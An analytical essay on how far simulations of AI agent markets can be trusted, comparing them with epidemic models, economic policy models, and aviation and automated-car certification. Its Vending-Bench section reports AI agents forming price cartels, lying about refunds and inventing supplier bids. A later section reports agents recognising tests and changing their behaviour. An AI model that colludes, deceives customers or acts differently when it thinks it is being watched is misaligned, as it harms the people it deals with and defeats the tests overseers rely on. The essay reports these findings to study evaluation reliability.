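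Estimates of what a different decision would have achieved are just as hard to check. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) estimated that locking down one week earlier would have avoided about 23,000 deaths in England. This estimate also came from a model by Ferguson's team, and Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that two critics accuse the inquiry of presenting speculation as fact. Nobody can rerun March 2020 to settle the dispute, but researchers can check the assumptions separately. Ferguson later estimated that infections had been doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days, which would multiply them by 3.2 to 3.7 in a week. Growth that fast makes a large effect plausible but doesn't confirm the exact figure.

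### Rules, shocks and dates

Agent-based models have the best record when the shock has already happened and they are used to predict how it will spread. The Oxford team knew which businesses had closed, and Imperial knew roughly how fast the virus was spreading. The equivalent for a simulated agent market is predicting what happens after a particular model provider goes offline. The simulation will probably predict the total loss more reliably than each company's share of it.

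For a proposed rule, such as a smaller price step, the models have been better at identifying possible side effects than at predicting how large those effects would be. A short calculation is worth trying before the simulation, because at Nasdaq it would have revealed the most important side effect.

None of these models correctly predicted when a crisis would begin. The Oxford team entered the lockdown date as an input, and Imperial set the start of its epidemic to match deaths that had already occurred. Similarly, a simulation can find that the server fails when a thirty-fourth agent connects, but it can't predict when somebody will switch on that agent. The operator can still avoid the failure by counting the connected agents and refusing new ones before they reach the limit.

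## When agents and people change after the test

In the polling example, the operator can prevent an overload by refusing the thirty-fourth agent. But a company the operator turns away still wants prices, and it may pay the owner of a connected agent to fetch them. That agent then sends 60 requests a second instead of 30, and 33 agents are enough to cause an overload. The simulation was accurate for the agents it contained, but the operator's limit gave people a reason to change those agents.

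### The Lucas critique

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) objected to how economists used large statistical models to judge policies. They estimated from past data how households and firms respond to prices and taxes, then simulated a new policy with those responses held fixed. Lucas argued that households and firms decide how to respond by taking into account the policy they expect, so a new policy changes their responses.

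One of Lucas's examples is inflation. Sellers see their own prices at once but learn about prices elsewhere only later. When prices rise faster than they expected, they mistake part of the rise for extra demand for their own goods and produce more. Suppose output goes up by 0.5 per cent for each percentage point of unexpected inflation. As long as everyone expects 2 per cent inflation, years with 4 per cent will have 1 per cent more output, and a statistical model will show a stable relation between inflation and output. If the government then keeps inflation at 4 per cent to get the extra output, people come to expect 4 per cent and the gain disappears.

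More data from the earlier period would not have exposed the problem. Lucas stresses that accurate short-term forecasts are not evidence that a model can evaluate a new policy. Likewise, validating a simulated market against last year's records doesn't show that it can predict the effects of a new trading rule. Testers also can't count on people adjusting slowly. Lucas points out that when a tax surcharge is announced as temporary, people immediately change the share of their after-tax income that they spend.

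### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar problem in machine learning, in which deploying a model changes the data it is used on. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Customers may also rearrange their finances to get a better score, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. If the bank retrains its model on the new data and deploys it, the data change again.

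This can end at a stable point, where the model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate it with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In simplified form, the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ. Here μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The forecast is stable when

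θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ / (1 − ε)

When μ and ε are both 0.2, a model trained before deployment forecasts a 70 per cent chance of heads, but once it is in use, heads comes up 74 per cent of the time. After retraining, the model forecasts 74 per cent, and heads comes up 74.8 per cent of the time. With further retraining, the forecast and the actual rate both settle at 75 per cent.

At that point the forecast is exactly right, yet it doesn't have the smallest average squared error. A forecast of 83 per cent does. Heads then comes up only 77 per cent of the time, but the error is smaller because the coin has become more one-sided and so easier to predict. Retraining until the model stops changing therefore doesn't guarantee the best result, and the model may never settle if a small change in it has a large effect on the data. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that deploying the same model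 twice produces the same response, which is doubtful when the other participants learn.

### China's circuit breaker

China's stock-market circuit breaker may have changed the behaviour it was meant to control. In 2015 the main index, the CSI 300, lost 45 per cent in three months. Regulators responded with the circuit breaker, which took effect on 1 January 2016. A 5 per cent move in the index from the previous day's close would stop all trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move would end trading for the day.

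On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5 per cent limit at 1.12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the index hit the 7 per cent limit in less than seven minutes. On 7 January trading paused at 9.42 a.m. and lasted about a minute after it resumed. The regulators suspended the rule from the next day. A replay of the 2015 crash would have shown them when the rule paused trading, but the selling in the replay would not have changed in response to the rule.

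The suspected cause is the magnet effect, in which traders who fear being locked in sell earlier and push the price towards the limit. Fortune's *China's trading day only lasted 29 minutes* (2016) reported that traders sold after the pause to get out before the market fell 7 per cent.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, tested this with second-by-second data on index futures. As the index neared the limit, sudden price jumps became more likely. Demand for immediate trades rose, but the supply of standing offers did not. They found no such rise in jumps in a control period without the rule, when the index also moved far enough to have triggered it. However, neither volatility nor the chance that the next price change would be a fall increased near the limit. In contrast, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in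 *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, conclude from a model and data that volatility rises drastically as a market approaches a circuit breaker. The results probably differ partly because Jian and colleagues removed jumps from their measure of volatility.

The Chinese evidence comes from a rule that lasted four trading days, and traders had another reason to sell that week. A ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January, according to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders*. The coming expiry could explain why people sold, but it is a less convincing explanation of why prices jumped more as the limit got closer.

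### From 4 per cent to 1 per cent, and back to 3

Suppose a simulated market crashes in 4 per cent of runs. The tester adds a trading pause without changing the agents, and the crash rate drops to 1 per cent. The tester then retrains the agents with the pause in place, rewarding them for selling at a good price. Some learn to sell before the pause, and the crash rate rises to 3 per cent. The pause seemed to prevent three-quarters of crashes when the agents were fixed, but it prevents only a quarter once they have adapted. Detecting the smaller effect takes about 5,300 runs of each design, compared with about 420 for the larger one.

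An ecosystem changes in many other ways even if no one introduces a rule. A provider replaces the model behind an agent or trains the next one differently. Owners rewrite their agents' instructions and give them new tools, such as a payment account. The mix of agents shifts as one company gains customers. Users form habits, such as leaving larger purchases to an agent that has handled small ones well, and attackers learn which tricks work. A tester who knows little about other companies' agents may not notice most of these changes.

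### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

A series of tests in 2026 showed that training alone can change how agents treat their rivals. In Vending-Bench 2, by the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It starts with $500 and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. For at least one test, their instructions included a threat to shut down the less profitable ones, according to *Andon Labs*, a digest of Anthropic's test reports.

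Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, attributes part of this behaviour to training. Anthropic found that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty, and it removed that training for Opus 4.8.

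Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception or power-seeking of the earlier kind. But Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. It finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Some of this gap came from the reasoning setting, since at a lower setting the balances were $5,787 and $7,971 respectively. Andon Labs, which ran the tests, reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, while Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the bad conduct disappeared.

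The improvement did not last. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in an Arena match against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, a later model, Claude Opus 5, set a record balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that warranted refunds.

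A tester who filled a simulated market with Opus 4.8 sellers in May would therefore probably have underestimated how much collusion to expect in June. A market of Opus 4.7 sellers would also not have shown how easily their successor fell for scams.

### Simulated shops and a real one

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent bought a lot of them and sold them below cost. Employees talked it into offering discount codes, and after agreeing to abolish them, it was offering them again within days. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

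Simulated shops have done much better than real ones. Futurism notes that Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average in Vending-Bench 2, while an AI agent drove a real kiosk in a newspaper office into financial ruin. The comparison is unfair because the tests were months apart and Opus 4.6, the newer model, may have been more capable.

A more useful difference is in the customers, who almost always choose the cheapest product in the Arena. At Anthropic, they discovered that asking for a discount worked, and kept asking. The agent's discounts had changed the demand it faced, much as the bank's forecasts change its borrowers. Vending-Bench 2 draws on lessons from real shops and adds hostile suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. This makes it more realistic, but it can include only surprises that have already happened in real shops. Even Project Vend was partly simulated,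 because Andon Labs played the wholesaler and the agent's emails never reached anyone outside the experiment.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that recognises a test may also behave differently in the real market, so the test can exaggerate a danger or hide it. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation. In one run, it reasoned that the simulation allowed price coordination, joined a cartel and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34 per cent. In another, it declined to collude because that was "probably against the rules".

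The UK's AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8, when asked, distinguished records of real use from synthetic reproductions of the same tasks with 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 68 per cent for Opus 4.7. In 26.3 per cent of one set of trials, Opus 4.8 mentioned without being asked that it might be in a test, up from 21.7 per cent. In Anthropic's audits, such remarks have become somewhat more common in recent models but are still rarer than in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, both from 2025.

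Anthropic also suppressed the internal activity that represents recognition of a test and saw only modest changes in Opus 4.8's behaviour. This is reassuring about typical behaviour, but even a small change may matter for rare failures. Suppose agents in a simulated market recognise the simulation in 80 per cent of runs, and the market crashes in 1 per cent of those runs and 5 per cent of the others. The tester measures a crash rate of 1.8 per cent, but if agents in the real market behave as they do when they suspect nothing, the true rate is 5 per cent.

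More realistic tests are somewhat harder for agents to recognize. Opus 4.8 easily identified Anthropic's fully simulated conversations as tests, but had more trouble recognizing tests that continued a real work session in a real software environment. A tester can build such tests from an existing market's records, but not for a market that hasn't opened.

### Letting agents learn inside the simulation

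Economists responded to Lucas by letting the simulated people revise their expectations, too. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* shows how to do this with existing models of the US economy. Researchers can do the same with software agents by retraining them under each proposed rule, as with the scammer bots in WW. Language-model agents can instead keep memories of earlier runs, or a program can repeatedly rewrite their instructions and keep the versions that earn the most.

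The agents can learn only from actions that the simulation includes, and only in the way the tester has chosen. Nobody outside Anthropic could have simulated its decision to drop part of Opus 4.7's training. The rule-maker may also react, as China's regulators did after four trading days. Grossman notes in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that Lucas's objection also applies to the economists' remedy, and proposes modelling the choice of policy too.

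In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) want agents and their environment to evolve together without a fixed end, and they welcome unpredictability. This suits a search for unknown failures, but a tester choosing between two rules needs runs similar enough to compare.

### Empirical game-theoretic analysis

Retraining shows only where the agents ended up. Empirical game-theoretic analysis examines whether they could have ended up somewhere else. The tester lists some strategies, simulates combinations of them and records the average payoff of each. The tester then looks for equilibria, which are combinations where no participant would gain by being the only one to switch strategy.

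In an invented example, two large traders are in a falling market with the trading pause, and each can wait or sell early. The table shows one trader's average loss.

| | Other trader waits | Other trader sells early |
|---|---|---|
| No pause, wait | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| No pause, sell early | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| Pause, wait | $8,000 | $30,000 |
| Pause, sell early | $12,000 | $22,000 |

Without the pause, waiting is cheaper than selling, whatever the other trader does. With the pause, a trader who waits while the other sells may be locked in, so each does best by copying the other. Both traders waiting is now an equilibrium, and so is both selling. Waiting costs less only if the other trader is more than two-thirds likely to wait.

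This could explain the 3 per cent crash rate in the earlier example. Suppose half of the retrained populations learned to wait and crashed in 1 per cent of runs, while the other half learned to sell early and crashed in 5 per cent. For the second half, the rule made crashes more likely than they were with no rule. One possible remedy is an auction after the pause. If it reduced the loss from being locked in from $30,000 to $20,000, waiting would again be cheaper in every case in the table.

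The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents and strategies. Forty interchangeable agents choosing among five strategies can produce 135,751 combinations, and running each one 30 times would cost about $6 billion at the illustrative $1,500 per run. If the tester divides the agents into four groups of ten and assumes that all agents in a group use the same strategy, 70 combinations remain, and testing them would cost about $3 million.

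To find strategies missing from the list, the tester can train a new agent to do as well as possible against agents playing an equilibrium. If the new agent does better than the strategies on the list, the tester adds its strategy and repeats the analysis. An equilibrium is still only one possible outcome, because real traders may take months to reach it, or the population may change first.

### Designs that work for several populations

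A tester who can't predict the future population can simulate several possible ones and prefer a design that does acceptably with all of them. The figures in this invented comparison are crash probabilities.

| | Today's agents | Retrained agents | All on one model | More aggressive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading pause | 1% | 3% | 6% | 8% |
| Limit on order size | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% |

The pause looks better for today's agents, but the order limit is safer if the population might change. Choosing by the worst column gives whoever picks the columns a lot of influence over the result, since one unrealistically aggressive population can rule out a good design. Each population should therefore be one that could plausibly arise, such as when a provider restores the training it removed last time. The tester should also test changes in combination, because a more aggressive model may be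 harmless until most agents run on it.

### Expiry dates and retests

Results also need an expiry date, which testers can base on how fast the agents change. If owners replace their agents' models every four months on average, at random times, a quarter of the agents will have a new model after five weeks and more than half after three months. A tester who considers the results usable only while at least three quarters of the agents are unchanged would set the expiry date at five weeks.

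Some events should prompt a retest before the scheduled date, such as a new version of a widely used model, a new tool that can move money, or a rule change. A measurement outside the range that the simulation covered should also prompt one. For example, the tester may have assumed that agents would sell up to 0.3 per cent of their shares after a 1 per cent fall in price, when they now sell 0.5 per cent. The tester can begin with a few dozen runs of the most dangerous scenarios and repeat the full test only if those results have changed.

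Any change of model should prompt a retest of a simulated market, even if the new model is no more capable than the old one. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks requires a published analysis only when a model is "significantly more capable" than all those it has already analysed. That may be sensible for the risks it covers, but the two models treated rivals and scammers very differently even though Opus 4.8 was less capable overall than Mythos Preview. A retest can still miss failures, because it repeats scenarios written for the old agents and new agents may fail in others.

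### Strategies nobody has invented yet

Selling early to escape a trading halt was a known strategy long before 2016. Jian and colleagues trace the theory to a 1994 paper by Subrahmanyam, so China's regulators could have included the strategy in a simulation. Testers can't draw on earlier research for a strategy that does not exist yet.

Suppose the limit of 25 requests a second for each agent in the polling example also covers repeats. The rule passes every test with 40 agents, however they learn to behave. Then their owners each register a second agent, and the server receives 2,000 requests a second. Retraining would not have found this trick unless the simulated agents could open accounts. The table of payoffs and the range of populations would include it only if somebody had thought of it.

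The operator can rely less on foresight by limiting the total for each owner, or by reserving part of the server's capacity for essential requests. The operator can use a simulation to check that these limits hold against random and hostile behaviour. An owner could still persuade a friend to register, and the operator may learn of this only after it happens in the real system.

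## How driving and aviation regulators accept simulation as evidence

Aviation and driving regulators approve equipment based partly on simulated results, although no simulation can anticipate every trick people will think of. They ask for evidence that the simulation matches reality, and they limit the claims it can support.

### Flight simulators

Airline pilots do much of their training in simulators, so an inaccurate simulator could teach them the wrong reactions. In the United States, simulators are governed by Part 60 of the federal aviation regulations, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced in *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006). The company responsible for a simulator must supply measurements from the real aircraft, normally from flight tests, and show that the simulator reproduces them within set tolerances.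 For example, if the tolerance for rate of climb is 5 per cent and the real aircraft climbed at 2,000 feet per minute, the simulator must climb at between 1,900 and 2,100 feet per minute at the same weight, speed and engine setting.

For many years, flight simulators could only supplement training in the aircraft. Since 1980, the FAA has allowed them to provide up to 100 per cent of the required training, testing and checking, with better simulators qualifying to provide more. Simulators must pass regular inspections to stay qualified. In 2016, the FAA amended the technical standards in *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards*, mainly for training in bad weather and outside the normal range of flight, such as in a stall. A simulator's close match to the aircraft in ordinary flight is weak evidence that it will match in a stall, just as a market simulator's accuracy on calm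 trading days is weak evidence that it will be accurate in a market crash.

### Encounter models and the risk ratio

To approve a collision-avoidance system, an authority also needs to know which situations the system will meet and how often. The adaptive stress tests of ACAS X described earlier found ways it could fail, but did not measure how often it would. Engineers use an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft come close to one another, to estimate that rate. Kochenderfer (2009) traces such models to the mid-1980s, when they were crucial to certifying TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X.

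EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic organisation, used randomly generated aircraft encounters to assess ACAS Xa, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system meant as an alternative to the current TCAS II. Its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes how the team found about 1.6 million encounters in 12 million flight hours of radar data from nine countries. Of these, 22,876 were close enough to use in the safety model. The team counted how often features such as speeds, turns and climbs occurred, then drew random combinations of them to generate new encounters.

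Some of the recorded aircraft had climbed or descended in response to TCAS instructions. Where the data showed such an instruction, the team removed its effect, because otherwise the baseline would have left out some near-collisions that the old system had prevented. Trading records likewise include traders' responses to the rules of the time.

Most real encounters pose no danger because the aircraft are far apart horizontally. The team therefore generated only encounters in which they pass within 500 feet horizontally. Nine million of these represent about thirty billion flight hours. The team ran them with and without each system and calculated the risk ratio:

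R = near-collisions with the system / near-collisions without it

After weighting, there were 3,835 near-collisions without a collision-avoidance system. With TCAS II, about 188 remained, so R was 4.9 per cent. With ACAS Xa, R was between 3.7 and 4.2 per cent, or 142 to 161 near-collisions. These figures assume that pilots follow the systems' instructions.

The risk ratio depends on the encounters as well as the system. When both aircraft had TCAS II and followed its instructions, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) measured a ratio of 1.59 per cent with a US encounter model, while EUROCONTROL's ratio was below 0.2 per cent. The tests may differ in other ways, but a risk ratio is hard to interpret without a description of the encounters used to measure it.

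A good overall ratio can also hide near-collisions that the system causes. EUROCONTROL counted these separately from the ones the system failed to prevent. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, ACAS Xa caused more near-collisions than TCAS II, although both caused very few.

ACAS Xa also missed one of the criteria that European experts had labelled absolute requirements. It was supposed to issue an instruction in at least 95 per cent of very close encounters, but in the radar data it issued none in 13 of 86. Two expert groups accepted this because the missed encounters added little risk and ACAS Xa issued 60 per cent fewer instructions overall. EUROCONTROL explains that the criteria were written for development and served only as a guide for approval. The decision seems reasonable, since pilots may start to ignore a system that gives too many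 needless instructions. But experts who can waive a criterion after seeing the results can also find reasons to approve a bad system. It helps that EUROCONTROL published the original criterion, the failure and the reasons for accepting it.

### Certification and what the encounters left out

Simulation was only part of the case for ACAS X. Holland (2013) describes fifteen months of tuning before a proof-of-concept flight test. Two standards bodies, RTCA in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, then developed performance standards with tests that each manufacturer's version must pass. These tests connect the simulated program to the equipment in the aircraft. The first versions still exposed problems, which EUROCAE addressed in *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality Change 1* (2019). EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa, and EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, later proposed allowing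 it.

EUROCONTROL acknowledges gaps in its evidence. It generated about 390 encounters for every real one in the safety model. More runs reduce the random error but can't add a kind of encounter that the model doesn't represent. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, and investigators found that TCAS II performed very poorly in similar situations when one aircraft did not follow its instruction. The European encounter model built a few years later did not represent such situations adequately, so EUROCONTROL tested them separately.

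The simulated pilots were also unusually consistent, each responding to a first instruction after exactly five seconds and with the same acceleration. Blom, Hernandez Medel and colleagues object that existing validation methods only partly reflect variation in pilots and sensors. EUROCONTROL did test cases where one pilot ignored the instruction, and in those ACAS Xa's advantage over TCAS II grew to as much as 47 per cent.

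Too little European data existed to build a reliable model of encounters with more than two aircraft, so EUROCONTROL ran no simulations of them and relied on US tests. These encounters are rare in aviation, but they are the closest equivalent to an agent ecosystem.

Careful validation missed two recent faults in TCAS II equipment, which took more than a year to find and correct. EUROCONTROL therefore wants ACAS Xa monitored for as long as it is in use.

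### The rules for automated cars

The UN's rules for automated cars combine evidence from simulation, track tests, road tests, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring after the cars are sold. Simulation can cover thousands of variations of a situation, and track tests can check some of its predictions on a real car. Road tests add encounters with people whose behaviour nobody scripted. The manufacturer combines the results in a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the car is safe enough to put on the market.

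Twelve parties, including the US, China and the EU, approved a global technical regulation on automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A parallel regulation, No. 185, falls under an agreement by which countries recognise one another's approvals. It is not yet in force as of early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will be adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

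The new global rules for driverless vehicles require simulation tools to meet credibility criteria (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A late amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, also requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, the linked programs that simulate the car and its surroundings.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) introduced the EU's own rules, which define a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with a human driver in comparable situations. Like the comparison of ACAS Xa with TCAS II, this avoids having to set an absolute level of acceptable risk. The EU also limited each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift this limit, starting with cars that park themselves at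 no more than 30 km/h.

### A credibility assessment, item by item

The EU regulation includes principles for credibility assessment, which help an authority decide whether to trust a manufacturer's simulation. An invented example shows what such an assessment involves. A manufacturer wants to use simulation to show that its car stops in time when a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead. The car is travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second. Its stopping distance is

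d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the simulated car stops after 11.05 metres.

The assessor starts with the scope, which is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer wants to rely on the simulation. Here the scope is a dry road, daylight and speeds up to 40 km/h, so the simulation results can't support a claim about driving at 60 km/h or in heavy rain.

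The manufacturer next has to show where the reaction time and deceleration data came from, and whether the measurements were made with the same brakes and software as the car on sale. The assessor also checks the team's competence, because people who know the simulator but not the braking system may miss an unrealistic result.

To verify the program, the assessor can calculate the 11.05 metres by hand and compare it with the output. A program that updates the car's position only every tenth of a second may give a slightly different answer, so the manufacturer should repeat the run with shorter time steps.

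To validate the simulation, the manufacturer compares simulated stopping distances with those measured on a track. If the authority accepts an error of up to 5 per cent and the track tests stay within it, the real car should stop within about 11.6 metres, which leaves a margin of 40 centimetres.

That margin is small compared with the uncertainty. If worn tyres reduce the deceleration from 8 to 7 m/s², the car needs 12.15 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian. The manufacturer has to report this even if every track test with new tyres succeeded.

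The last item is change control. The manufacturer has to record which versions of the car and the simulator produced each result and decide which changes require new tests, because a software update that raises the reaction time from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds would also use up the whole margin.

*Simulation Credibility* (Hnilica, 2026) traces the assessment of vehicle simulations to NASA-STD-7009, NASA's general standard for models and simulations. The standard rates a simulation on eight factors, including its data, verification, validation, uncertainty and record in earlier uses. Separate ratings are more useful than an average, because excellent code can't make up for missing validation. Hnilica considers the scheme universal but says that crash approvals also need defined processes and measures of performance.

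### How well simulated driving predicts real driving

No general figure exists for how well simulation predicts track or road results, and one would be of limited use, because a simulator can predict braking accurately and still be poor at predicting whether a camera will recognise a pedestrian at dusk. *A Credibility Assessment Approach for Scenario-Based Virtual Testing of Automated Driving Functions* (Stadler, Montanari and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring how well the simulation matches reality in each scenario. The method reconstructs a real test drive in the simulator and scores how similarly the real and virtual cars behave. The paper's case study assesses one test bench, so its result doesn't transfer to other simulators.

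Some simulations leave out perception. A virtual-testing protocol from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, lets manufacturers assume the car perceives its surroundings perfectly. Such a test can show whether the car reacts correctly after detecting a pedestrian, but not whether it would detect the pedestrian in the first place.

Replayed traffic has the same weakness as a replayed trading day, because the other road users don't react. If the automated car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind may drive into it. The replay can also hide a danger, for example when the automated car would have startled a real driver into swerving.

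Manufacturers usually choose the scenarios and run the tests themselves, so they can easily overlook situations their cars handle badly. In April 2026, SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed guidance under which assessors could ask for evidence on missing scenarios and would run their own tests to check the manufacturer's results. Another proposal would let assessors do these checks in simulation. But if an assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, an error in it will affect both sets of results. EUROCONTROL reduced this problem by having two outside organisations use their own simulators to examine its aircraft encounters.

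Regulators are also discussing whether simulation could replace physical tests in other vehicle rules. They have not yet decided how to handle uncertainty and safety margins, or what qualifications assessors need.

### What carries over to agent ecosystems

These methods are hard to apply to agents mainly because they depend on conditions that agent ecosystems often lack. Physics limits what an aircraft can do in the next five seconds, while a language-model agent can send almost any message. Some parts of an ecosystem are as predictable as brakes, though, such as a server's capacity or an exchange's rules for matching orders. A regulator could reasonably accept simulations of those parts first.

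Air traffic also changes slowly enough to measure. EUROCONTROL used radar data, collected mostly over two years, to replace encounter models that were more than ten years old. If owners replace their agents' models every four months on average, as in the earlier example, almost every agent will have a new model by the end of a two-year study. A marketplace records every order, so it can collect data much faster, but only once it is open.

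An encounter between two aircraft lasts about a minute and rarely affects the next one, so engineers can simulate millions of encounters separately and add up the results. A systemic failure among AI agents may develop over days and involve hundreds of them, so simulating short encounters between two agents separately would miss it.

Responsibility is also clearer for cars than for populations of AI agents. Under the EU's rules for automated parking, the manufacturer alone is responsible for compliance, even when other companies help operate the system. In a market where agents have many owners, the closest equivalent is the marketplace operator, who can demand evidence from each owner and suspend an agent, but an open network has no operator with these powers.

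The risk ratio also works well for comparing two versions of an agent. Suppose an operator simulates 10,000 sessions based on real demand, and 50 end in an overload with the current agents and 40 with a new version. The ratio is 0.8, so the new version has fewer overloads overall. If only 25 of those 40 sessions also failed with the current agents, however, the new version has prevented 25 overloads and caused 15. The operator should find out what those 15 have in common before approving the new version.

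### A minimum file for an agent ecosystem

Suppose the operator of the server in the polling example wants to raise the number of agents from 20 to 30. The server must still recover quickly from an outage. A file that an authority could accept would need at least the following:

| Part of the file | What it would contain in this example |
|---|---|
| Claim and scope | With up to 30 agents of listed versions, the server clears its queue within three minutes of a ten-second outage |
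| Responsibility and competence | The operator answers for the whole system and each owner for its agent; the file names the people who built the simulation |
| Data | Logs of how often agents send requests and how they react to refusals, with every assumed value marked |
| Comparison | Recovery takes 15 seconds with 20 agents and 90 seconds with 30 |
| Verification | Hand calculations for simple cases and a record of every run, including failed ones |
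| Validation | Predicted recovery times of 18 and 45 seconds after planned outages of two and five seconds, compared with measured times |
| Uncertainty and omissions | At 32 requests a second per agent instead of 30, recovery takes four minutes; the simulation leaves out owners who register a second agent |
| Independent check | An outside team chooses further scenarios and repeats some runs with its own code |
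| Change control and monitoring | New model versions trigger a retest; the operator limits each agent to 31 requests a second and watches the length of the queue |

The claim is deliberately limited to what happens after a particular outage, so to support it the operator doesn't need years of records on how often outages occur. The planned outages test the prediction on the real server, but they are shorter than the ten seconds in the claim, so an authority might ask for a ten-second test with 20 agents before allowing 30.

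Before a market opens, its operator could still submit the comparison between designs and the list of assumptions, but a regulator would have little reason to accept a failure rate calculated from them.

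## Dividing the work between simulation and staged rollout

Estimating the failure rate reliably requires data from real use. Staged rollout provides this data while limiting the harm a failure can do. The operator first releases the agents to a small share of users or traffic, and expands the release only if measurements stay within set bounds.

### From sandbox to full release

| Stage | What is real | Possible harm | What the operator can undo |
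|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The agents, and sometimes the platform's own software | None outside, unless the isolation fails | Everything |
| Shadow running | Live data and the agents' decisions, which have no effect | Leaked data, extra load on servers | Everything except a leak |
| Closed trial | Actions, among people who agreed to take part | Losses to participants and to anyone the agents contact | Most files and payments, but not messages that people have read |
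| Small share of traffic | Ordinary users, who may not know about the release | Losses to a few per cent of users | The software version, but not what users did because of it |
| Wider shares | The agents' combined effect on prices, queues and one another | Losses to the whole market | Less at each step, as people come to depend on the agents |

In shadow running, a company's new purchasing agent might receive every real request and decide what to order, while the old agent places the actual orders. The tester can compare thousands of decisions at no risk to suppliers. But suppliers never see the new agent's orders, so they can't react to them, and replaying a past trading day has the same weakness.

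Reid and colleagues recommend a similar sequence and treat any discrepancy between two stages as a reason to investigate before moving on. They also warn that people supervise a pilot more closely than the full system, which can hide failures. An employee who approves every order in a closed trial will stop two agents from buying the same stock, but there may be nobody checking orders after the full release.

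California law requires such stages for driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to deploy, and each phase takes 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

A rollout stage without failures supports only a limited claim. If a marketplace has a million sessions a day and the new agents handle 1 per cent of them, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below about 1 in 23,000 sessions after a week without failures. That bound applies to a market in which 99 per cent of the agents are still the old ones.

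### Why a small release can miss a systemic failure

Suppose the new agents sell when prices fall, as in the earlier calibration example, and the strength of this feedback, g, grows with their market share s:

g = 1.25s

The total fall is then 1/(1 − g) times the original shock.

| Market share | Feedback g | Amplification | 1/amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0125 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.0625 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
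| 20% | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.625 | 2.67 | 0.38 |
| 80% | 1 | No bound | 0 |

At a 1 per cent share, news that would by itself lower prices by 5 per cent lowers them by 5.06 per cent, and nobody would notice the difference. At 50 per cent, the same news lowers them by 13.3 per cent. At 80 per cent, every fall causes another just as large, so in the model the selling never stops.

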